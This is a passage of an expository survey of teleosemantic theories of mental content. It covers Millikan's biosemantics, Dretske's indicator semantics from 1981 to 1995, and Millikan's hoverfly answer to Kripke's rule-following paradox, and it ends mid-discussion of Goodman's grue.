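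The hearers of a command don't usually need it to match how things already are. Millikan illustrates the difference with an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone has a list of groceries. If it is a shopping list and doesn't match what is in the bag, the contents of the bag are wrong. If it is an inventory of what the person has bought, the list is wrong. The inventory is a *descriptive* representation and the shopping list is a *directive* one.

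A directive representation, such as a desire, has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about a certain state of affairs, and that state of affairs is its content. Most of a person's desires may go unsatisfied, and some, such as a desire to square the circle, cannot be satisfied. This is compatible with the theory if functions can go unperformed.

The content of a descriptive representation comes from how the consumer performs its function rather than from the function itself. Suppose I believe that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief may help me to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. For either use to succeed in the Normal way, there has to be an umbrella in the closet, so that is the belief's content, and staying dry is not part of it.

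Simple signals often have both descriptive and directive content. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks run to her and eat. The call's function is to bring them, so it has directive content, roughly "come here and eat". But running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food there, so the call also has the descriptive content "there is food here now". Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee's dance is another, since it concerns both where the nectar is and where to fly.

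A pushmi-pullyu signal can go wrong in two ways. If the hen calls where there is no food, the call is false, and if the chicks stay where they are, it is unfulfilled. Such a signal is more primitive than a belief combined with a desire. An animal with separate beliefs and desires must combine them by some kind of inference before it can act, whereas the hen's call makes the chicks run without that step. Millikan finds pushmi-pullyu representations in human life too. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence both describes the meeting and ends it. She thinks intentions are probably of this type as well, because they guide what we do and also represent what we will do, so that we can plan around it.

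Ward (2026) is stricter than Millikan about directive content, arguing that directive representations belong in an explanation because they help show how a system achieves an outcome when conditions vary. A directive state must therefore be separable from any particular behaviour. The beaver's splash leads to one fixed response, so it seems unlikely to pass this test. Failing it would not affect the descriptive half of Millikan's theory, on which the account of false alarms relies.

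### Does the mapping explain anything?

Millikan has sometimes presented the mapping as the basis of representation, with function added only to explain error. In a 2004 book, she wrote that teleological theories must "ride on more basic theories of representation". In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (2013), Nicholas Shea argues that this reverses the correct order.

An *isomorphism*, in the simplest sense, is a one-to-one pairing of two sets. Shea gives the example of a music class to which each parent brings one child. Pairing the children with their own parents is an isomorphism, but so is any random one-to-one pairing of the children with the adults. Mathematicians usually require that the pairing also preserve some structure. If the families sit in a circle, for example, the child on Anna's left belongs to the adult on the left of Anna's parent. But if we can choose the structure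 freely, this requirement rules out no pairing, because for any pairing and any relation among the children, we can define a matching relation among the adults. So if signals only had to be isomorphic to what they represent, they could represent almost anything.

Shea tests the point on two invented codes for the distance to nectar. (His bees waggle more often when the food is closer, unlike those in the calculation above.)

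| Number of waggles | Distance in the regular code | Distance in the scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code follows no obvious pattern, but it is just as much an isomorphism. If ancestral bees had responded to three waggles by flying 60 metres, and this had fed them because the dancers waggled three times when there was nectar at 60 metres, then three waggles would mean 60 metres. The actual relation between past dances and past nectar, together with how the followers responded, explains the bees' success. The theory uses these facts to pick out a mapping, so the mapping cannot itself give the dances their content.

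This seems right. Millikan accepts that a mapping may be as bizarre as you like, which would be odd if the mapping itself did the explaining. Shea thinks his conclusion clarifies her theory rather than refuting it. His conclusion also protects the theory from the complaint, which he credits to Godfrey-Smith, that isomorphisms are too easy to find to explain what anything represents.

The two codes differ over new cases. If no bee has ever waggled six times, the regular code still assigns six waggles a distance, 50 metres, while the scrambled list assigns none. Similarly, a dance at 84 degrees to the vertical can have a content even if, by chance, no bee has ever danced at that angle. Shea explains this by how the bees' mechanisms work. If a single mechanism turned numbers of waggles into distances throughout the period of selection, then selection favoured producing and using dances according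 to that general relation, which extends to six. A sceptic will ask why the mechanism was not selected for a relation that agrees with the regular code up to five waggles and then departs from it. This is the quus problem applied to bees, and Lewis's appeal to simplicity is not available here if bizarre mappings are allowed, so the answer has to come from the history of the mechanism.

Shea thinks some mappings are useful in their own right. On a map of Oxford, the shortest route in centimetres is also the shortest route on the ground, so someone can use the match between distances on the map and distances in the city to plan a new journey by measuring lines on paper. Bees that follow a dance benefit only because each dance tends to go with nectar in a certain place, and they would benefit just as much from an equally reliable scrambled code.

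### Does the consumer alone fix the content?

In the beaver example, the consumers' needs seemed to settle what the splash meant. Papineau states this as the general view. On his account of monkeys' alarm calls, the consumers' behaviour determines the truth condition, and a call is true in the circumstances to which that behaviour is suited. Many readers have taken Millikan to hold the same view, on which the producer has to exist but makes no difference to the content.

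Millikan rejects this reading. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, she explains that "Biosemantics" suppressed the producer's role because its main aim was to distinguish her theory from causal ones, but that chapter 6 of the 1984 book had made the role plain. The producer's job is to make signals that match the world by the rule the consumer relies on, and it can have this job only if past producers had some way of doing it. But her statements have not been consistent. In a 2003 encyclopedia article, which Shea quotes, she described herself and Papineau as claiming that "only the uses to which mental representations are put" matter to their content.

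The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a problem that shows why Millikan might want her theory to include the producer of a message. Suppose someone believes that all stars are hot. Some stars are so far away that nothing about them could ever affect this person, so the belief would be just as useful if only the other stars were hot. Peacocke asked why the belief isn't then only about the stars that can affect the believer, and called this the problem of reduced content.

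Millikan replies that the mechanisms that form beliefs cannot vary them according to which facts will one day affect the believer, so producers could not have been selected for following a mapping rule that required this. She adds that most general beliefs concern small groups in which every member matters, such as the belief that all the cookies have been eaten or that all the family's bicycles are in use. If we have special mechanisms for general beliefs, they were presumably kept because of cases like these, and the same mapping rule then applies to beliefs about stars. The second part of the reply depends on a guess about how such beliefs evolved, as she more or less admits. The first part doesn't, but it works only if producers help to fix content.

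More recent work on animal signals makes the producer's contribution an explicit condition. Withrington argues that a signal is about a state of affairs only if the signal benefits its receivers when that state obtains and, in the relevant circumstances, the state helps cause the sender to signal. The beaver's splash meets the second condition if danger caused the splashes that saved beavers in the past, even though floating logs caused most of the others.

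## Dretske from 1981 to 1995: content as what a state has the function to indicate

Millikan's theory starts from what the users of a signal need from the world, whereas the American philosopher Fred Dretske started from what a signal reliably correlates with. He added functions because reliable correlation alone could not explain error, and between 1981 and 1995 he changed his mind more than once about where those functions come from.

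### Information that cannot be false

Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) borrowed its starting point from the mathematical theory of communication, with which engineers measure how much information a channel carries. Dretske wanted to say *what* information a particular signal carries. As Dretske explained in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if two conditions hold:

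- given r and k, the probability that s is F is 1;
- given k alone, that probability is less than 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

Dretske argued that any lower figure would have odd results. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but only 0.83 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. A message could also get lost in a chain of copies, even though each copy carried the information in the one before. Finally, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so it would be strange to say she has the information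 that it is.

No instrument seems to meet this standard, since a voltmeter's spring might always weaken. Dretske replied that we ignore some possibilities when we talk about information, just as we call a refrigerator empty despite the air inside it. He used the term *channel conditions* for the circumstances we treat as fixed, and admitted that choosing them is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. The link between a signal and its source must also be more than a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be at 22 degrees.

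In this sense, nothing can carry the information that it is raining unless it is raining. Dretske thought false information was not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. He later called the relation *indication* and dropped the reference to what the receiver knows, because knowledge is itself a mental state with content. On the revised definition, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, state A indicates state B if B obtains and, as long as the channel conditions hold, the probability of B given A is 1. This definition is more exact than Grice's natural meaning but leaves no more room for error.

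### The child who calls a plane a bird

Dretske explained how a belief can be false by comparing it with a symbol on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such a role to a pattern of nerve cells, but Dretske thought learning could. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until some state in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. These lessons determine what that type of state means. If she later sees a plane and says "bird", the state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and her belief is false.

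The lessons also have to determine which of two things a state means when one always comes with the other. All water contains oxygen atoms, yet a child who learns about water does not acquire a state that means oxygen. Dretske's answer was to test her on rust, which contains oxygen but is not water. If she doesn't call it water, she has not learned to respond to the presence of oxygen.

A similar test goes against Dretske in the case of the plane. Fodor objected in 1984 that we have to consider what would have happened if a plane had flown over during the lessons. The child would presumably have said "bird" then as well, since seeing a plane makes her say it now. So the lessons linked her state with birds or planes, although she met only birds, and her later answer is correct. Dretske could not easily reply that only the actual samples count. He held that if someone lived on a planet with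 both water and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that she can't tell from water, and learned the word "water" from samples of XYZ alone, her concept would cover both liquids.

Dretske might have said that the teacher would have corrected the child if a plane had appeared. Fodor thought neither of them could use this reply, because it makes the content of the child's state depend on what the teacher intended to teach, and a naturalistic theory cannot take intentions for granted. (Trained neural networks raise a similar question, since people usually choose the training examples.) Fodor also doubted that there is a moment when a child stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest. And if error is possible only after a learning period, innate information can never be false.

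However, correction does not always need a teacher. An animal that eats a poisonous berry falls ill regardless of what anyone intended, and Dretske's later theories rely heavily on such consequences.

### The bacterium and the bar magnet

In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske proposed that a state's content is what it has the function to indicate. A state can fail to perform its function, so a state with the function to indicate rain can occur on a dry day and misrepresent the weather.

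People give instruments their functions, so Dretske looked for an organism that would show what he called "nature's way of making a mistake". His candidate was a marine bacterium that oxygen kills. It contains *magnetosomes*, tiny magnets that line it up with the magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's field slopes downward towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down. As Frankel explained in *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981), this takes the bacteria towards the mud, which has little oxygen.

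If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium lines up with that instead, and the magnet can lead it to the surface, where it dies. As Feser (2010) describes it, the bacterium's magnetic state means that there is oxygen-free water in a certain direction. It still means this when the magnet has turned the bacterium the wrong way, so the state is false.

Dretske did not think he was entitled to this description. Magnetosomes led ancestral bacteria to oxygen-free water by lining up with the local magnetic field, so we could equally say that their function is to indicate local magnetic north. In that case, the magnetosomes beside the bar magnet perform their function correctly, and the bacterium dies without any error. A third possibility is that their function is to indicate the earth's magnetic north. The table compares the three for the bar magnet and for an invented case in which a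 current has carried oxygen into the mud.

| What the state has the function to indicate | Beside the bar magnet | When there is oxygen in the mud |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of oxygen-free water | false | false |
| The direction of the earth's magnetic north | false | true |
| The direction of local magnetic north | true | true |

Whenever magnetosomes helped the ancestors of these bacteria, the state was true on all three readings, much as the woman's past sums fitted both plus and quus. Millikan's theory favours oxygen-free water, because swimming along the field helped the bacteria only when it led them there. But Dretske's functions are functions to *indicate*, and a state that indicates oxygen-free water by indicating the local field seems to have the function of indicating both.

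Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors are genuine representations. Even if bacteria are too simple to represent anything, the problem also affects people. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, which is why she walks over and sits on it. But her visual system can indicate the chair only by indicating the light it reflects and the pattern that light makes on her retinas. Philosophers call things close to the sense organs *proximal* and things farther out *distal*, and the question of why her perception is about the chair rather than the light or the retinal pattern is the *problem of distal content*.

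### A creature that keeps learning

Dretske's remedy began with a second sensor. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes a bacterium that can detect the brighter light near the surface as well as the magnetic field. Either can send it in the right direction, so neither is necessary, and it seems wrong to say that its state is about just one of them. But the state could still have the function to indicate "magnetic north or less light". That content is true beside the bar magnet, so the state would not misrepresent anything there. Adding more sensors would only make the disjunction longer.

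Dretske therefore required that the creature be able to go on learning new cues by association. Imagine a mouse with an internal state, R, that makes it hide:

- at three weeks old, only the smell of the cat triggers R;
- at five weeks, the smell or the bell on the cat's collar triggers it;
- at eight weeks, the smell, the bell or the creak of the cat flap does;
- at twelve weeks, some time after the cat has lost its collar, the smell, the creak or a shadow on the stairs does.

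If R had the function to indicate whatever was on the current list, its content would have changed three times in nine weeks. None of the lists describes R's function throughout, but "a cat is near" does. Suppose that, at eight weeks, the wind moves the cat flap and the mouse hides. If R means "smell, bell or creak", it is true, because the flap creaked. On Dretske's account, R means that a cat is near, so the mouse has made a mistake.

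Philosophers have disputed the remedy since Loewer's *From Information to Intentionality* (1987). A critic might accept that R's content keeps changing. Richardson replies for Dretske that we think of content as staying the same over time, since the word "cow" still refers to cows when a speaker learns new ways of recognising them. But this reply relies on our existing idea of content, which the theory is supposed to explain. A better defence is that the changes need explaining. The bell became a trigger when it went with the cat and stopped being one when it no longer did, and a list of cues doesn't explain why the cues changed.

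The critic could also propose a fixed list of every cue the mouse could ever learn. A mouse could probably learn to hide from almost any sound, including a refrigerator's hum, so R would then be true nearly all the time. If the critic limits the list to cues that go with cats, R is about cats after all.

A harder problem is that the mouse has contact with cats only through its senses. The bell became a trigger because it accompanied the smell, or perhaps the pain of a scratch, which are also proximal. R might have the lasting function of indicating that smell or pain and whatever predicts it. To exclude this, Dretske would have to say that hiding from the smell helped mice only because there were cats. That is a good answer, but it seems closer to Millikan's theory than to a theory of indication.

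The remedy also seems to exclude too much. If a creature can represent distal things only when it can learn new cues for them, then innate perceptual systems can't represent or misrepresent them. Peter Schulte proposed in 2018 that a perception is about something distal if, among other conditions, a *constancy mechanism* produces it. Such a mechanism keeps a perception steady while the stimulus varies. For example, a chair looks about the same size from four metres as from two, although its image on the retina is half as tall.

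Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, objected that the core of this proposal was just a restrictive version of Dretske's, and concluded that Dretske's was preferable. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that the Dretskean alternative was not viable, because it faced an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. There is reason to worry about both. Much of perception may not involve open-ended learning. And if learning can give a state new functions, then each new cue may change what R has the function to respond to, so the problem of changing lists recurs as a problem of changing functions. Neander's later treatment of distal content, which grew out of work on frogs, does not rely on learning.

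Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, thought that Dretske was going to "desperate lengths" to explain error because Dretske assumed there is always a fact about what a mental state really means. Dennett's example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Panama once minted a coin, the quarter-balboa, that such machines also accept. In the United States, the machine makes a mistake if it accepts a balboa. If a Panamanian company chooses the machine because it accepts balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake. If the machine arrives in Panama by accident, its state when it accepts its first balboa means nothing in particular. Many philosophers would agree about the machine, but Dennett held that the same goes for people. If he is right, nobody has to decide what the bacterium's state means, but some human answers will be neither mistakes nor correct uses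 of a different rule.

### How learning recruits an indicator

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske still treated the power to misrepresent as essential. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes him as saying that only a system with this power has "something approximating meaning" when it gets things right. He also wanted to show that what people believe helps to explain what they do. Nerves and muscles might seem enough to explain why someone who believes there is beer in the refrigerator walks to it, regardless of what her belief is about.

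A thermostat illustrates his answer. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. A drop in temperature explains why the strip bent this evening and switched on the heating, but not why its bending switches on the heating rather than, say, opening the garage door. It does so because someone who knew that the bending indicated the temperature connected the strip to the heating. In an animal, learning can make the connection.

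Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, explains the process with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar delivers food while a light is on:

1. At first, an internal state C indicates that the light is on, but has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
2. The rat presses the bar while the light is on and gets food.
3. After enough rewards, C begins to cause the rat to press the bar.
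4. C has come to cause this movement because of what it indicates, and it now has the function to indicate it.

Dretske called this process *recruitment*. Richardson gives the example of a kitten, Zoey, who learned to run to her dish at the sound of food being poured. If she later runs at the sound of marbles, the state that makes her run has failed to perform the function learning gave it, and she has made a mistake. The state's content also helps explain her behavior, because the sound of food is the reason the state makes her run. Zoey's own history gives her state its function, as natural selection does in Millikan's examples of beavers and bees.

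In this book, Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement that a creature must be able to keep learning new cues for its states to have a determinate content. He still held that a state's content can explain behaviour only if the animal acquired it by learning.

### Stich's butterflies and the rat's switches

The sound of marbles would presumably have brought Zoey running during her training too, so Fodor's objection remains. Dretske could reply that nobody was pouring marbles in that kitchen. His 1988 book allows indication to depend on local conditions, so a ringing doorbell can indicate a visitor in his neighbourhood even if animals press the buttons in other places.

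Stich asks how large a neighbourhood is. Birds find monarch butterflies foul and soon learn to avoid them. In Stich's example, viceroy butterflies look just like monarchs but taste perfectly good, and they are common at one end of an American state, rarer towards the middle, and absent from the other end. The internal state that makes a bird avoid these butterflies indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but can only indicate "monarch or viceroy" where there are many. Stich sees no principled way to decide whether a bird in the middle makes a mistake when it avoids one of the rare viceroys. But a theory can survive some borderline cases, and there may be nothing more to know about this one.

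Stich's other example is a bigger problem for Dretske. When the experimenter closes one switch, the light in the rat's cage comes on and a second switch connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, and that pressing the bar will bring food. Dretske gave no analysis of functions that determines which of these the state has the function to indicate, and Stich's intuitions did not settle the question.

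Suppose the experimenter disconnects the dispenser but leaves the light working. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. If its state has the function to indicate the light, the state is true and the rat is just unlucky, but if its function is to indicate that food is available, the state is false. The bacterium raised the same problem, with a magnetic field in place of the light, but the rat can learn. Richardson found Dretske's own reply to Stich inadequate but thought that a fuller analysis of functions would solve the problem. That analysis would have to determine whether the state's function is to indicate what the rat detected or what made pressing the bar worthwhile.

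In 1992, Godfrey-Smith argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although the way it fails points towards a better theory. Learning can recruit a state because of something that the state never indicated. Rats will learn to press a bar that delivers food only some of the time. Suppose that when a light is on, only one press in five brings food. The rat's internal state has then never indicated that pressing will bring food, because indication requires a probability of 1. So learning cannot have recruited the state for indicating this, even though the rat learned to press because of the food. The state did indicate the light, but if that is all it can have the function to indicate, the theory gives it the kind of proximal content that Dretske was trying to avoid. He could accept a probability below 1, but his own 1981 arguments count against every lower figure.

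Millikan later raised difficulties for the notion of a function to indicate. A selected-effect function must be something a state does, but indicating the light seems to depend on what causes the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a version that avoids this difficulty, in which sensory systems have the function of *producing* states that carry information.

### Evolved and acquired functions

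By the time of *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske distinguished the functions that evolution gives a sensory system from those its states acquire through learning. In both cases, a state's content is what it is supposed to indicate. For example, according to *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, a state that is supposed to indicate that it's dark has the content "it's dark".

A speedometer shows how the two kinds of function can differ. The factory makes the needle respond to how fast the axle turns, and the owner then marks the dial to suit the car's wheels. If the wheels have a circumference of 2 metres, ten turns a second move the car 20 metres, which is 72 kilometres an hour, so the owner marks that point "72". If the owner later fits wheels with a circumference of 2.2 metres and forgets to change the dial, a needle pointing to 72 still indicates the axle's speed correctly, but the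 car is travelling at about 79 kilometres an hour.

On Dretske's view, a perceptual experience is like the position of the needle, and a belief is like the number on the dial. How things look to someone depends on what evolution gave her senses the function to indicate, while what she believes they are depends on what she has learned. When Joan sees the fox at dusk, her experience may be accurate about a small, dark shape while her belief that it is a cat is false. Dretske had already separated experience from belief in the 1980s, when he wrote that someone who glances round a room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28.

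The 1995 theory allows innate senses to misrepresent, which was impossible under the learning-period proposal and the 1986 remedy. But it still has to explain why an innate sense is about a chair rather than the light coming from it. It also doesn't solve Kripke's puzzle. The woman who has never added a number as large as 57 learned by having her smaller sums corrected, and those corrections all fit quus as well as plus. If learning gave her state its function, the theory must explain how that function extends to sums she has never tried.

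## Millikan's answer to Kripke in 1990: the hoverfly's rule

The community view concedes to the sceptic that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means plus. Kripke contrasted this with a *straight solution*, which would show that the scepticism was unwarranted. Millikan offered one in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke–Wittgenstein Paradox*. She argued that someone who means plus has the purpose of adding in the same sense that a heart has the purpose of pumping blood. If that person answers 5 to 68 + 57, the answer is a mistake because it fails that purpose, whatever she or her neighbours are disposed to say.

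### Purposes that nobody expresses

Kripke had asked for a standard that a speaker's dispositions could fall short of. Purposes set such standards, since someone can have a purpose without achieving it. Millikan therefore proposed that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it. She did not think a larger set of dispositions could supply the standard, because people are also disposed to correct themselves wrongly. She wrote that she often did this herself when adding long columns of figures.

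The most familiar way to have a purpose is to express it, aloud or in thought. But if the woman tells herself "I'll add these", she must also have the purpose of letting those words guide her in one way rather than another. If she had to express that purpose too, she would need yet another purpose to guide her use of the new words, and so on without end. Millikan concluded that "root purposes must be unexpressed purposes". She then distinguished three ways of conforming to a rule:

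- coinciding with it, as the woman's past sums coincide with quus;
- purposefully following a rule that one has expressed;
- purposefully conforming to a rule that one has not expressed.

Millikan called purposeful conformity to an unexpressed rule a *competence*. To explain how a competence differs from coincidence, she chose the hoverfly because it is very unlikely to have any inner statement of its rule.

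### The male hoverfly's turn

Male hoverflies spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. They also dart after pebbles, midges and distant birds. The biologists Thomas Collett and Michael Land worked out in 1978 how the males steer. A male does not fly towards the female. He turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will meet her path. A fixed rule is enough for this because females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he always accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. The rule, as the 1990 paper gives it, is:

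- turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180 degrees.

The angle is how far the female's image lies from the centre of his retina, and the angular velocity is how many degrees it moves each second. Both have a direction, so let clockwise be positive. In Millikan's example, the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second. Then 60 − 10 = 50, and 50 − 180 = −130, so the male turns 130 degrees anticlockwise. (Adding 180 gives a clockwise turn of 230 degrees, which leaves him facing the same way.)

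A rough calculation shows where the tenth comes from. If the male accelerates at 32 metres per second squared, he can catch this female after about 0.39 seconds. By then she is about 2.4 metres past the place where he was hovering and half a metre to one side. To reach her there, he must fly about 11 degrees off the line directly away from where he first saw her. The rule gives 10 degrees.

Millikan claims that the male has the purpose of conforming to this rule. He inherited a mechanism that spread through the species partly because it made males turn in this way, which brought them together with females. The mechanism has other regular effects, such as attracting predators, but these do not help explain why it survived. A blind male still has the purpose, although he has no disposition to conform. If the wind blows a male round to the correct heading, his turn coincides with the rule but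 shows no competence, because that is not how his ancestors conformed to it.

Turning by the formula is a means to something farther from the fly's body. Millikan wrote this second rule as "If you see a female, catch it". A male that chases a bird may turn by exactly the right angle and still fail to do what the turn is for. He conforms much more reliably to what she called the *overkill rule*, which is to dart after anything that covers about half a degree of his retina. But only the chases that ended with a female produced descendants, so the overkill rule is not his purpose. (Whether history also determines what an animal's perceptual states are about is a harder question, which philosophers have mostly discussed in connection with frogs.)

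### The quoverfly

Suppose that no female has ever passed a male in such a way that her image moved clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase in history then fits another rule as well, which Millikan called the *quoverfly* rule:

- if the image is moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, do nothing;
- otherwise, turn as the hoverfly rule requires.

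One day an image appears at 60 degrees, moving at 505 degrees per second. Under the hoverfly rule, the male should turn 170.5 degrees anticlockwise (60 − 50.5 − 180 = −170.5), but under the quoverfly rule he should stay where he is. If he does stay, a list of past successes cannot settle whether he has made a mistake, which is the question Kripke's sceptic raised about answering 5 instead of 125.

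Millikan answers that a function depends on what explains the successes as well as on what happened in them. The hoverfly's ancestors caught females because they turned by the formula. The exception for images moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second adds nothing to this explanation. In her comparison, a fur-lined red coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

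In a harder version of the case, Millikan supposed that every normal male has a blind spot: the mechanism cannot respond to these velocities at all, because of some limit on how nerves can do the calculation. The quoverfly rule then fits everything males have ever done and everything they are disposed to do, so a simple dispositional theory would make it their rule. Millikan still denied that it was, because staying put at those velocities never helped any ancestor to mate, whereas turning by the formula did. Every male in the species therefore fails to conform to his own rule when he stays put at those velocities.

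The blind spot is important to the argument because it shows how a purpose can extend beyond every disposition. But the version with the blind spot is also easier to dispute than the first. A mechanism with no gap would respond to a new velocity as it does to the old ones, which gives us a physical reason to extend the rule, much as Shea extended the bees' code to six waggles. The blind spot removes this reason. A critic could say that selection kept the mechanism for turning correctly at the velocities it can detect, and that it has no function at the others. Millikan can reply only that "at the velocities it can detect", like the redness of the coat, adds nothing to the explanation.

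### From the rat to "plus"

Nobody is born able to add, so Millikan also had to explain how an animal can acquire a purpose by learning. She used John Garcia's studies of rats. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse any food that tastes the same. It does not avoid food that only looks the same, nesting material it dragged home that day, or territory it had just explored. So the rat seems to have an inborn mechanism for avoiding poison by conforming to a specific rule: if illness follows eating a substance, never again eat anything with that taste.

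Suppose a rat eats soap and falls ill. The inborn rule and this fact together entail a new rule, "Do not eat what tastes like soap", and following it is now one of the rat's purposes. Millikan called this a *derived function*, one that a new item gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it. The rat has this purpose even if no rat before it ever fell ill after eating soap. Similarly, the male hoverfly in the example has the purpose of turning 130 degrees, even if no male has ever seen an image at exactly that angle and speed. Dretske's account of learning left it unclear how a learned function could extend to cases the learner had never met. On Millikan's account it can, because it comes from a general inborn rule.

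A derived purpose need not benefit the animal. If an infection, rather than the soap, made the rat ill, avoiding soap doesn't protect it, but the rat still has the purpose of avoiding soap. A rat that came to avoid corn in the same way might starve as a result. The activity need not seem natural either. When a circus poodle rides a bicycle to get its dinner, it balances on purpose but makes the audience laugh by accident. Critics have doubted whether a theory based on ancestral selection can give functions to traits that first appear in an individual's lifetime. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the doubt rests on common misunderstandings of Millikan, and that every selected-effect theory needs derived functions.

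People learn in more complicated ways than rats do, and they learn new ways of learning. Millikan thought that a finite number of inborn mechanisms must nevertheless account for all of it. She called the rules that these mechanisms have the function of following *Homo sapiens* rules. Her argument about "plus" then has four steps:

1. Meaning something by "plus" requires an unexpressed purpose of responding to the word in one way rather than another.
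2. Ordinary human purposes are biological purposes. Otherwise, the whole apparatus of belief, desire and intention would be an accidental by-product of systems that evolved for something else, and it is hard to think what.
3. So what a woman means by "plus" comes from *Homo sapiens* rules applied to her experience, as the rat's aversion to soap comes from its rule applied to its illness.
4. People with the same sort of cognitive equipment and the same sort of training in arithmetic therefore mean the same thing.

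The one exception is a person whose arithmetic comes from a total breakdown of their cognitive systems. They may have no purpose when they see "plus", and would then be neither right nor wrong.

Philosophers have disputed the second step. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* answers a version from 2004, in which Millikan denied any interesting theoretical line between biological and intentional purposes. The article draws on biologists' distinction between proximate explanations, which concern how something works now, and ultimate explanations, which concern why it evolved. Intentions and the nerve mechanisms behind them may both have functions, but it does not follow that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. Millikan's choice between biological purposes and accidental by-products seems to leave out the possibility that a person's intentions could depend on systems with biological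 functions without getting their content from those functions.

### Playing another game and losing this one

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Millikan and Kripke agree that people mean plus for "external" reasons. Kripke locates these reasons in how other people respond to a speaker, while Millikan locates them in what the speaker has learned and in what the speaker's ancestors' ways of learning did for them.

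Millikan explained the difference by comparing speaking with playing a game. Someone who intends to play chess with the others but has the wrong idea of how the knight moves is not playing the game she intended, like a speaker who does not know the language properly. Someone who has no wish to play chess and moves the pieces by her own rules is playing another game, like a speaker of a different language. Comparing a speaker with her community is a good way to detect either case. But a person can also know a game perfectly and lose. In jackstraws, players try to lift one straw from a heap without moving the rest, and a player whose hand shakes has failed even if everyone else's hand shakes too. Millikan thought that speaking falsely was like this, and that learning the community's language better would not prevent it.

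The two accounts therefore give different verdicts on some of the cases that Kripke's readers discuss.

| Case | Community view | Millikan's view |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary schooling, one healthy woman insists that 68 + 57 is 5 | People stop saying that she means addition | A mistake, if her schooling gave her the purpose of adding. If she has chosen to use quus, she is playing another game |
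| After a brain injury, a man always forgets to carry | A mistake, as long as most of his answers agree with other people's and he accepts correction | A mistake even if he rejects every correction, because the injury does not change his purpose |
| Everyone gets the same sum wrong and nobody ever notices | Nobody is ever entitled to call it a mistake, though the facts of arithmetic stay the same | Everyone is mistaken, because each of them has failed in a purpose of their own |

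Millikan's verdict on the last case is more natural, and it also fits Boghossian's example of the people who mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night. In her account, the community plays its role earlier: by teaching a child, its members help determine which rule the child acquires the purpose of following. If a village had always taught its children to say 5, they would mean quus, as on Kripke's account. But if everyone had learned ordinary addition and began to say 5 this morning, they would all be wrong.

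The verdicts on the first two cases are harder to apply. A teacher who watches a pupil forget to carry cannot see whether the pupil has the purpose of adding and keeps failing at it, or missed a lesson and acquired some other purpose. Kripke described how people decide when to say that someone is adding. Millikan's theory concerns what would make that decision right, so it does not replace Kripke's description.

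Millikan also thought that speakers can share a meaning without relying on the same evidence. Male houseflies have the same rule about catching females as male hoverflies, but they follow it by tracking the females rather than by plotting an interception. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, spoke English even though she must have used quite different evidence from most speakers to tell whether her sentences were true. So people can share a purpose, such as saying "It is snowing in Atlanta" only when it is snowing there, while each uses their own fallible tests. Kripke replaced truth conditions with the circumstances that entitle people to make a statement, whereas Millikan treated those circumstances as means to truth. Anthony Chemero, who reviewed the collection in which the essay was reprinted, wrote that it had convinced him that a naturalist can explain truth as correspondence to the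 world, which he had thought impossible.

### Natural kinds, human rules and very large sums

Millikan's treatment of the quoverfly assumes that the extra clause is a complication, but a sceptic can invent vocabulary in which it isn't. Let "to quurn" mean to turn by the formula, except when the image is moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, and then to do nothing. The quoverfly rule becomes "quurn", and the hoverfly rule now has an exception. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had already done the same with colours. Something is *grue*, roughly, if it is green and people examine it before some future date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green.

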